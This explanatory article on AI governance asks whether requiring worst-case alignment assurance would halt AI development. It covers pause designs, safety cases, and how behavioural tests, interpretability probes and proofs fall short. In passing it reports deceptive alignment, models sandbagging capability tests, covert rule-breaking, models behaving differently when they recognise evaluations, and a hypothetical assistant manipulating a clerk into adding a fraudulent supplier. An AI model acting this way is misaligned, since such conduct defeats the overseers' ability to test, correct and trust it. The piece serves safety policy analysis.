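# When requiring worst-case alignment assurance would pause AI development

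## Worst-case assurance, capability thresholds and pauses

Worst-case alignment assurance is evidence strong enough to rule out catastrophic misaligned action by an AI system in every situation it could meet, including when it is hiding its aims. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would let developers build systems above a certain capability level only if they can produce this evidence. If no known method produces it, development stops at that level without anyone ordering a stop. How demanding such a rule is depends on what the evidence has to show, which capability level triggers the requirement, which activities must stop there, and what would allow them to resume.

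### Two kinds of evidence about a system

An AI system is aligned, in the plain sense of the word, when it acts as the people responsible for it intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The humans may be developers, users, a community or society at large.

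Worst-case assurance is meant to address misalignment, in which a capable system works toward something its developers never intended. This differs from incompetence, such as a medical model recommending the wrong dose because it learned from poor data. It also differs from misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist may be doing exactly what its user wants.

Some definitions of alignment cover the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), for example, defines alignment as the problem of keeping a system's objectives and behavior compatible with human values even under worst-case and adversarial conditions. Under that definition, a system can have a long record without failures and still not be aligned. The ordinary meaning of alignment is more useful here because it leaves open how much evidence a rule should require.

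Suppose an AI office assistant files documents and pays invoices, and it gets one task in a thousand wrong by misplacing a letter or paying an invoice twice. Someone notices, corrects the mistake and adds the case to the developer's retraining data. The company cares about average performance, and the assistant's past record is a good guide to that. This record is typical-case evidence, meaning evidence that a system behaves as intended in the situations that tests and ordinary use happen to sample.

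The same error rate is no longer reassuring if the assistant controls something that nobody can restore, such as the only copy of a hospital's records. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a thousand tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. In five thousand tasks it passes 99 percent. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only delays the problem until around a million tasks. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people using such systems every week, so that many tasks would not take long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same point about repeated exposure, and adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many others.

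Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew the boundary between these two situations in *Low-stakes alignment*. He defines stakes as low if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. His formal target is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, that grows no faster than ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision then approaches zero as T grows. If ρ = 1 and k = 10, the bound is on the order of 10,000 after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision.

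Whether meeting the target prevents catastrophe depends on ρk, the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it. If ρk is as large as all there is to lose, a developer can meet the target and still lose everything. The assurance also has gaps when stakes are low. The standard proof covers a well-behaved class of training problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He also warns that a world of small decisions can still gradually go badly wrong if people cannot understand what the systems in it are doing.

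Typical-case evidence can fall short because some harms are irreversible, and also because the sample itself may be misleading. Unlike a faulty brake, an AI system might behave better because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. If a deceptive system and a well-aligned one would both pass a test, a pass leaves the odds between them roughly where they were, and the developer cannot use it to determine which one it has built. Navaie suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception, but that seems too strong, given that a well-aligned system would pass as well.

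Other industries set limits on the risk of rare disasters. Commercial aviation, for example, aims to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie cites this figure as an analogy but declines to adopt it as a target, because alignment lacks the historical failure rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make such a number meaningful. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The estimate is weak because it rests on ten papers and one coder, but it suggests that alignment researchers do not routinely produce worst-case evidence.

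The worst-case standard developed in alignment research as a way to sort ideas. In *My research methodology*, a 2021 post, Christiano proposed looking for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He called this "a much higher bar", put the chance of finding a method that meets it at 25 to 50 percent, and expected no literal proof of safety even then. A researcher whose idea fails the test can try another, but under the proposals discussed here, a developer would have to stop if its system failed.

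### Lines, commitments and safety cases

A rule that is stricter for some AI systems than for others needs a capability threshold, a level of ability above which the stricter requirement applies. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, sets one at the point where a model could enable a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. This example comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' published safety policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. The most common thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, while only some of the policies include tests for a model that deceives its developers.

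A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold, which separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. A model may be able to help someone build a weapon and still pose little risk because its developer has put strong safeguards in place. Under a rule based on a capability threshold, crossing the threshold shows that a system could do harm, and the developer must then show that it will not.

A conditional commitment is a promise to put stated safeguards in place, or stop, if a system reaches a stated capability. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and deployment is delayed if necessary. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, states the condition more bluntly, so that development or deployment must halt until Y exists. G42's policy, for example, requires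 the company to pause further work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the level of security the model requires.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily, and their designers did not intend them to halt development. Developers can continue below the capability threshold, and they have a reason to get Y ready before they reach it. This works as long as people know how to build Y. Most existing policies also set Y well short of certainty, with phrases such as "acceptable" risk or risk "sufficiently" reduced. The proposals at issue here keep the conditional form but make Y worst-case alignment assurance.

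Reviewers usually judge whether a developer has met the requirement by assessing a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into a scope, an objective, arguments and evidence. They put the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

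Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried. The evidence consists of capability tests, expert consultations, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

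An argument from inability fails once the model becomes able to cause a catastrophe. The developer then has to argue that safeguards would contain the system, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The second claim is about alignment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) assesses safety cases of this sort against established practice in fields such as aerospace and chemicals. Its own example analyzes two hazards, one of which is deceptive alignment, in which a system feigns agreement with its developers.

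A safety case is a format, however, and the standard it applies can be strict or lax. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the aim of safety assurance as confidence in "sufficient risk reduction". Worst-case alignment assurance is a stricter standard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* allows that worst-case analysis does not rule out success in restricted settings, so this assurance may be achievable for a narrow system in a closed setting. It is difficult for general-purpose systems because nobody can list all the situations they might face.

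### What a rule can stop, and for how long

A rule can forbid training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it, and much of the disagreement over pauses comes from confusing the three. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters on data until it has the desired abilities. Internal use begins when staff start using the model for their work, for example on the company's own code. Release makes the model available to outsiders.

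A ban on release substantially reduces the risk of misuse, since outsiders cannot use the model unless they steal it. It protects much less against misalignment, because a system with its own aims could pursue them inside the company, using the access staff have given it. Training also carries risks. METR notes that a company with poor security may be creating a model that thieves could steal, and that developers can detect and address certain problems, such as deceptive alignment, only during training.

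Existing rules differ in how early in a model's life they apply. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI proceed with development, sale or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. That provision covers internal use but does not require anyone to stop training. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

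Pauses also differ in how they end. A fixed-date moratorium might forbid new training runs above a certain size for two years, then end regardless of what researchers had learned. Its advantage is that everyone knows what it requires and how long it lasts.

A cap on computing power forbids any training run that uses more than a given number of calculations, say 10^26, the size of the run in the safety-case sketch above. Smaller projects continue, and the cap stays until someone raises it. Inspectors can check how many chips a developer uses, and for how long, more easily than they can measure a system's abilities. But as training methods improve, developers get more capability out of the same computation. A fixed cap therefore gradually permits more dangerous systems than intended.

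A halt that lasts until a standard is met has an exit condition, which sets out what developers must show, and to whom, before work resumes, rather than a date or a fixed size. Microsoft promises in its policy to pause development and deployment until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk". Under OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, development at the highest capability level halts until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be, so even the standard is still to be written.

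Only this last kind of stop has a length that depends on evidence about safety. It could end within a week if the evidence already exists, or last for decades if the evidence is very hard to get. It can also begin without anyone choosing it. "Halt" here means any stop to building or using systems above the line, whatever the rule behind it is called. A de facto pause is a halt that results from a requirement nobody can yet meet, without an order to stop.

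In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of" systems with more dangerous capabilities. Their standard was acceptable safety. This section considers what would happen if a rule required worst-case alignment assurance instead and nobody could yet provide it.

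## Why the requirement can amount to a halt

A de facto pause follows from a rule together with three claims about the world:

1. A rule forbids certain developers from going past the line without worst-case alignment assurance.
2. No method supplies that assurance.
3. Nobody waives the rule, revises it or accepts weaker evidence in its place.
4. One of those developers reaches the line.

This developer therefore stops at the line until a method exists. Anyone who thinks such a rule would not halt development has to reject one of the premises.

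*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a version of this argument. It describes a commitment that someone might have written in 2020, with deceptive or misaligned behavior among the triggers, and claims that models have since met or nearly met every trigger. It concludes that companies should pause because nobody knows which mitigations would be appropriate. The post asks companies to act as if they had made this commitment, but nobody wrote it in 2020, so a company that declines to pause is not breaking a promise.

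### Dropping each premise

Suppose first that a rule requires less than worst-case assurance. One example is a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's set of conditional commitments. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines the stopping point as the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous "until protective measures improve". That wording doesn't specify how much they must improve, so a developer without worst-case assurance can continue if it convinces its reviewers that its new safeguards are good enough.

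*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a 2025 post, describes a standard closer to the one at issue here. A developer's safety case would have to show that its activities carry very little existential risk, perhaps less than 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime. This standard is weaker than worst-case assurance because it tolerates a small chance of catastrophe, but it is also broader because it covers model theft and power grabs by insiders as well as misalignment. According to the post, no company's framework came close to clearly committing to meet it.

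If a method of providing the required assurance exists, the rule delays development and adds expense. The developer gathers the evidence, reviewers check it, and work resumes. The method does not have to exist when legislators pass the rule, as long as it exists by the time a developer reaches the point where the rule applies. The next section covers whether any current method qualifies, but there is a general reason to expect that none does.

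*RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 post by a researcher at Anthropic, explains why the requirement can amount to a halt by distinguishing capability evaluations from safety evaluations. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers, while a safety evaluation tests whether it would ever try. The researcher thought that careful engineering could make capability evaluations reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations reliably. A regulator could therefore tell when a developer should stop, but would have no reliable way to tell when it could resume.

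The post openly accepts this. It recommends leaving the safety test for takeover-capable models blank in the rules until researchers understand models well enough to fill it in. The hope is that this happens in time. If it does not, developers "get blocked on scaling" until someone solves mechanistic interpretability, the problem of working out what a model is doing from its internal computations.

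The premise that nobody relaxes the rule can fail. A government can grant a waiver, or a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. Reviewers can also start accepting weaker evidence without changing the text, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

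Commenters on *RSPs are pauses done right* worried most about this last possibility. One feared that safety advocates would win a rule that seemed to imply a later pause, but companies would then continue with regulators' backing because they were doing everything practical. The same commenter suggested asking companies to accept criteria they did not strongly expect to meet. If they all refused, that would show that the policies were "a means to avoid pausing".

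The argument that the requirement amounts to a halt assumes that no method exists for producing the evidence and that nobody relaxes the rule, but the first assumption makes the second less likely. The harder the evidence is to produce, the longer the halt lasts, and the more a halted developer gains by escaping the rule. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* predicts that pausing until such a case existed would take many years and destroy a company's position at the frontier, so any company would be unlikely to pause alone. The argument is stronger if the rule is a law, which a company cannot repeal by itself, and if the law also binds the company's rivals.

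Finally, the rule stops nobody if no developer reaches the line. Some people doubt that current methods will ever produce systems capable of a takeover. They can support such a rule and expect to lose little, because if they are right it will never apply. Developers also have to know when they have crossed the line. If a model above the line deliberately underperforms on the capability test, its developer could believe it is below, and work would continue.

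### Which activities stop, and for whom

A halt caused by this requirement could range from one company postponing a product to every developer in the world no longer training larger models.

*We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post, describes a pause near the broad end of that range. The pause would cover general improvements in AI capabilities beyond the state of the art, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms that could contribute significantly to those improvements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) also proposes halting dangerous advances in capability, but would preserve access to safe current applications.

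Activities that a rule doesn't cover can continue during the halt. If it covers training but not chip production, the stock of chips keeps growing, and the first training run after the halt can be much larger than the last one before it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 post, argues that a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have ambiguous effects on global risk, both for this reason and because development might move to places with laxer rules. The post is more favorable to a global pause that includes hardware, but calls one unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk.

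Policymakers need to decide separately whether alignment research may continue under the requirement. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes red-lighting, which means blocking dangerous development, from green-lighting, which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. He argues that a workable regime usually needs both, along with room for alignment research on actual AI systems. A rule that blocks this research may prevent developers from doing the work they need to meet the rule's conditions for resuming development.

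The number of developers under the rule matters at least as much. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a leading company slows down and uses its advantage to work on safety. Suppose a company is one year ahead and its own rule halts it for nine. After the first year, its nearest rival reaches the same point and continues, so the halt delays the most advanced AI development by only one year. If the company stays stopped, it falls behind its rivals, although it can still publish safety research that others may use.

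A national law removes this problem among companies in that country but not between countries. A voluntary agreement would have to let each company check that the others had stopped. In a recent essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The Lawfare article's author has also argued that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages American AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly.

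### How long the method takes

Once a rule specifies what must stop and for whom, the length of the halt depends on when the required assurance method becomes available. Karnofsky writes that broad agreement on AI's risks and solid practices for managing them could take decades to develop, as they did in other industries. *We're Not Ready* also considers decades plausible, but describes a series of small advances with a pause after each. Each pause would end when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and another might begin soon afterward.

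A simple model illustrates how the length of the halt depends on the pace of research and the distance to the line, though it is not a forecast. Suppose a method for worst-case assurance arrives at a constant rate h per year, and a developer will reach the line in c years. At h = 0.1, a method that has not yet arrived has roughly a 10 percent chance of arriving within the next year. At h = 0.5, the chance is about 39 percent.

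There is a halt only if the method has not arrived after c years, and the probability of that is exp(−hc). A constant rate also means that past waiting tells nobody anything about how much waiting is left, so the average remaining wait is always 1/h. Multiplying the two gives the expected halt:

expected halt = exp(−hc) / h

| Rate h | Years to the line, c | Chance of any halt | Expected halt |
|---|---|---|---|
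| 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 9.0 years |
| 0.1 | 4 | 67% | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | 14% | 0.27 years |

Having three more years before the line shortens the expected halt much more when research is fast than when it is slow. The reduction is more than three quarters at h = 0.5 but only about one quarter at h = 0.1.

Outcomes also vary widely around the averages. In the bottom row, the method arrives in time in about 86 percent of cases, and in the rest the halt lasts two years on average. At the slower rate, a halt that has begun lasts ten years on average and has a one in twenty chance of lasting more than thirty. Someone deciding whether to accept the rule might care more about that chance than about the average.

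The formula can turn a forecast into a rough length for the halt. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* gives companies less than a 20 percent chance of making such a case if, within four years, they build AI systems that outperform the best human experts at essentially all cognitive work. Setting the chance of a method within four years at exactly 20 percent gives h ≈ 0.056 and an expected halt of about 14 years. A lower chance would make the halt longer. The conversion is crude because the forecast is one person's judgment and also covers security against theft by the most capable states, which is a separate problem from alignment.

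The model assumes that the halt does not change h. A halt might raise h by moving money and researchers to the missing method, or lower it by keeping researchers away from the systems they need to study. The effect could be large. In the first row of the table, if h doubled to 0.2 as soon as the halt began, the expected halt would fall from 9.0 years to 4.5.

A constant rate is doubtful even before the halt, because AI systems below the line may speed up the research. The same post describes an optimistic case in which developers have one year with systems that triple the pace of research and another with systems that multiply it by ten. The post halves the benefit to allow for delays and other frictions, which leaves about six extra years' worth of work. Adding them to the second row of the table lowers the expected halt from 6.7 years to 3.7, if research then returns to its old pace. But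 about five of the six years come from the tenfold systems, and developers would first need good reason to believe that those systems were not sabotaging the work.

The most important assumption is that a method for worst-case assurance will eventually be found. The rule has no end date, so if there is any chance that such assurance is impossible for general-purpose systems, the expected length of the halt is infinite. That average is useless for deciding whether to adopt the rule. The decision then depends on how likely an endless halt is and whether someone would eventually change the rule.

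### Whether a requirement is still different from a ban

A proposal for a "conditional pause," made in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, would require developers to stop improving a system's capabilities once standard tests show that it has reached a set level of danger, with some margin for error. They could resume only after presenting sufficient evidence that the risk will not arise. In one example, a company pauses when its model can complete 80 percent of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80 percent reliability.

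This proposal differs from an unconditional pause, such as a ban on every system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The case for the conditional version is that it should be easier to pass, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing and most people accept that developers should not build very dangerous systems. Its effect depends largely on what "sufficient" means. If ordinary test results are enough, developers may be able to proceed quickly. If it means worst-case assurance, the proposal supplies the first premise of the argument above. Some of the proposal's broad appeal may come from this ambiguity, since people who expect a brief check and people who expect a long stop can both support it.

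One critic preferred a ban on very large models until regulators could evaluate them, and asked how that differed from a conditional pause. The author replied that "more powerful than GPT-4" is also a criterion for what is too dangerous, but a cruder one. *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that people who want a pause presumably have a condition for ending it in mind, and should write that condition into the rules. It says people who want a permanent stop could use the same rules with thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet".

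The terms also overlap in proposals for a global stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for preparations that may lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. The Halt is a ban with an exit condition, and a developer stopped by it might see no difference between that and a requirement nobody can meet.

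California has had a rule of this kind for nuclear power since 1976. According to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020), the state stopped building and licensing new fission reactors until the federal government implements a solution for disposing of radioactive waste. The law, as given in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), exempts four named reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. For any other plant, the state's energy commission must find, among other things, that a demonstrated disposal technology exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it.

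Daily Journal's *Is California ready to revisit nuclear?* (2026) reports that nobody has met the condition in the fifty years since. The headline of Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) calls the law a ban. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists moratoria that depend on a waste repository alongside outright moratoria, and observes that all of them limit or prevent new nuclear development. For a utility that wanted to build a reactor in California in 1990, the requirement would have had the same effect as a ban.

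In principle, the exit condition still distinguishes the restriction from an outright ban, which takes a political decision to lift. If the federal government approved a working disposal technology, the commission could make its finding and the restriction would lift without a new vote. In practice, California may make a political decision to lift it before the waste condition is met. Legislators are already reconsidering the law because of rising energy demand, climate goals and an oil shock. An exit condition is therefore most useful when someone can realistically meet it and an official has the authority to confirm that it has been met.

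The requirement can also give developers a reason to look for the method. A company that finds it may proceed, whereas solving the problem would not end a two-year moratorium early. *RSPs are pauses done right* relies on this incentive when it predicts that blocked companies would move resources from building larger models to interpretability. California's law gave the utilities it stopped little of this incentive, because only the federal government could approve a disposal technology. AI developers can at least work on alignment themselves. But the same incentive also encourages them to produce evidence that only looks convincing, and if they come to believe that the standard is impossible to meet, lobbying against it will serve them better than research.

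The burden of proof determines whether development continues while nobody knows if a system is safe. Karnofsky notes that some people want to delay AI development until risk management is mature enough to give high assurance, while others cite the same immaturity as a reason to delay regulation. Development continues if regulators must prove danger, but stops if developers must prove safety. A ban also stops development, but lifting it requires persuading a legislature, which may use any standard it likes.

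A ban can be more flexible than a worst-case requirement because legislators reconsidering it can weigh the harms of further delay against its benefits. Carlsmith thinks that deciding when to resume should involve this comparison. He objects to proposals that would lift a halt only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, because other existential risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during the wait, and safe advanced AI might reduce them. Reviewers applying a worst-case requirement cannot approve a system on the grounds that waiting has become too harmful, unless someone first changes the rule.

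## Whether any method gives worst-case assurance today

The argument that requiring worst-case alignment assurance would halt AI development depends on there being no method that provides it. A single method could defeat the argument, but its results would have to hold in situations nobody has tested and for a system that is hiding its aims. The main candidates are behavioral testing, inspection of a model's internals, statistical estimates of rare failures, formal proof and containment. Developers can also combine several of these in a safety case.

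### Tests that find no failures

In a behavioral test, developers give a model many tasks and count the harmful responses. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate for which that chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives a cutoff of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

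A thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Even one in a million may not be low enough for systems that hundreds of millions of people use every week.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that a model has a given harm rate and that its rate is half as high. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, a clean result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the higher rate is 1 percent, but by a factor of only 1.3 if the higher rate is one in a thousand. In the second case, someone who began at even odds would still think there was a 44 percent chance that the model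 had the higher rate.

Kaur also calculates that if 100,000 independent trials are the most anyone can run, a perfect score cannot double the odds in favor of the safer hypothesis for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur's audit of eight test suites found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Skilled attackers can learn more from each trial than a fixed list of prompts would reveal. If an attack makes dangerous models misbehave nine times in ten and acceptable models one time in ten, a failed attack cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence in Kaur's one-in-a-thousand example. But Kaur chose the attack's success rates as an illustration, and measuring them would require models that researchers already knew to be dangerous in the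 relevant way. For systems that hide catastrophic aims, researchers have to rely on artificial examples.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes perhaps the strongest claim for testing. It bounds the probability that the next input will trigger a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The 3/n calculation assumes that testers chose n in advance, but this bound stays valid however often they check their results. Testers can continue until the bound falls below a chosen threshold, at which point, according to the paper, they can stop and the developer can deploy the system.

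That would be useful to a company that wants to know whether its office assistant is ready, but it falls short of worst-case assurance. The threshold leaves some chance of an unseen failure, and there is a small chance that the bound itself is wrong. More importantly, the basic version of the method assumes that testers draw inputs independently from a single distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies if the system meets a different mix of situations in use.

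### When use differs from testing

Suppose a model always fails when it controls industrial equipment and never otherwise, and only one test in ten million gives it that control. A tester who runs three million tests has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would then report a failure rate below one in a million. If customers later use the model to control equipment in one task out of a thousand, its failure rate will be one in a thousand. The tester made no statistical error, and further analysis of the same results would not reveal the problem.

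Developers can narrow this gap by drawing test inputs from real conversations, which works best when people will use the new model much as they used its predecessor. But a model above the line has abilities that earlier models lacked, so there is no record of how people use those abilities or what situations they lead to. The gap is therefore likely to be widest for the systems the rule covers.

Kaur adds that a model's passing has to reflect a real property of the model, not just that it has learned to pass. Otherwise a model could, without any deception, do well on every test in a familiar style and fail when someone phrased the same request differently. The problem is worse if the model can recognize tests, because its behavior may depend on whether it detects one.

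### When a system recognizes the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published a study in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the model's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from over 10 percent to under 1 percent.

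Part of that improvement may have come from the model recognizing the tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions.

A model's ability to recognize tests can weaken the 3/n bound. If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, those trials provide no information about how it behaves in use. Suppose it recognizes 99 of every 100 tests. Three million clean trials then contain only 30,000 informative ones, so the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and there would be no bound if the model recognized every test.

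Testers do not know how many trials to discard, because they usually look for awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. This misses any model that recognizes a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues report an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests, while its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0 percent to 2.3 percent, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

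Asking afterward also does not establish whether the model noticed during the task that it was being tested, because the question itself may prompt it to consider that possibility. The higher figure measures what the model can work out when asked.

Researchers also disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. If that pattern is general, simulations will understate how often such systems act unsafely in real use. The comparison does not prove that awareness caused the difference, however, since some tasks might be both easier for the model to recognize as tests and easier to handle safely. In one episode, a model suspected a test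 and considered refusing, but then guessed that it was supposed to carry out the dangerous instruction and did so.

Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in which adding or removing statements of awareness changed the answers little or not at all. This makes typical-case evidence somewhat more trustworthy. It helps less with worst-case assurance, where the concern is a system whose good behavior depends on being watched, even if most systems' behavior does not.

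*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had so often stated that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Looking inside the model

A deceptive system and a well-aligned one may behave identically in every test, but their internal computations must differ somewhere. Interpretability research could therefore tell them apart even when behavioral testing cannot. This hope motivated the 2023 proposal that blocked developers should resume scaling once researchers understood models well enough.

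Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current methods can detect that a model has recognized a test without mentioning it, which is much simpler than detecting a hidden aim. Researchers can judge a detector only if they know the right answer in each case, so the team built a model that would reveal that answer.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep producing the sign without mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0 percent of answers when the model was told in its instructions only that it belonged to this family, and in 94.3 percent when it was also told that it was being evaluated. The sign therefore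 seems to track whether the model believes it is being evaluated, at least on that kind of task.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared. They used three kinds of detector:

- A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and treats the result as a score for awareness.
- The Jacobian Lens translates internal activity into the words that it makes more likely.
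- An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained to answer ordinary questions about internal activity, such as whether the model believes it is in an evaluation.

None of these recovered the label reliably, and they did not consistently do better than chance.

The experiment may understate how well the detectors work. The sign is an imperfect label, because in tests of whether models take harmful actions while working independently, it appeared in only 0.4 percent of answers even when the instructions said that the model was being evaluated. The researchers also built every detector on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, so that no detector could learn what the sign meant. Retraining may have changed the internal activity enough to make the detectors less accurate. That activity could still contain the relevant information, and a better method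 might find it.

The task was easy in other respects, because the model relied on obvious cues, such as the format of exam questions, and the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for. Someone inspecting a model for a hidden goal would not know what form the goal took, or whether the model had one.

Even a perfect detector would find only the property its builders thought to look for. Worst-case assurance requires showing that nothing in the network could produce a catastrophic action, and that would take something close to a complete account of how the model works.

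### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has studied how to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two approaches on small language models.

One approach is importance sampling. The tester searches for inputs likely to cause the rare output, samples them much more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose the failing inputs have a natural probability of one in a billion and the tester draws them once in every thousand trials. Each failure then counts for one millionth of an ordinary observation, and the tester can estimate the true rate from a few thousand trials instead of several billion.

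The other approach fits a probability distribution to the scores the model assigns to possible outputs on ordinary inputs, then extrapolates to the extreme values at which the rare output would appear. Both approaches beat random sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

These results show that testers are not limited to the 3/n bound if they can use more than the model's final answers. But the rare event was a small model producing a particular word or part of a word, on inputs from a distribution the researchers had defined. A catastrophic plan is much harder to define, and nobody can write down the distribution of everything a general-purpose system will encounter.

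Hidden behaviors are also the hardest case for both importance sampling and extrapolation. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a long secret password, a search will almost certainly miss the password, and importance sampling will give an estimate that is far too low. Extrapolation does not need to find the password, but it assumes that extreme cases follow the pattern of ordinary ones, and a behavior that depends on a password does not.

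### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every situation within its assumptions, rather than a sample of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out what such a proof would require for an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate. The proof may instead establish a limit on the probability of a violation.

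Engineers can already provide something like worst-case assurance for a narrow task. Suppose a company places a small program between its AI office assistant and its bank account. The program rejects any payment that is above $500 or goes to a supplier not on an approved list. Engineers could prove that the program will never let such a payment through. The proof holds even if the assistant is deceptive, because it concerns only the program and does not depend on the assistant's aims.

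Even if the proof is correct, the company could still lose its money. The engineers' world model might leave out the clerk who maintains the list of suppliers, and the assistant could persuade the clerk to add a fraudulent supplier. The specification might also fail to express what the company wants, since a thousand payments of $499 would satisfy it.

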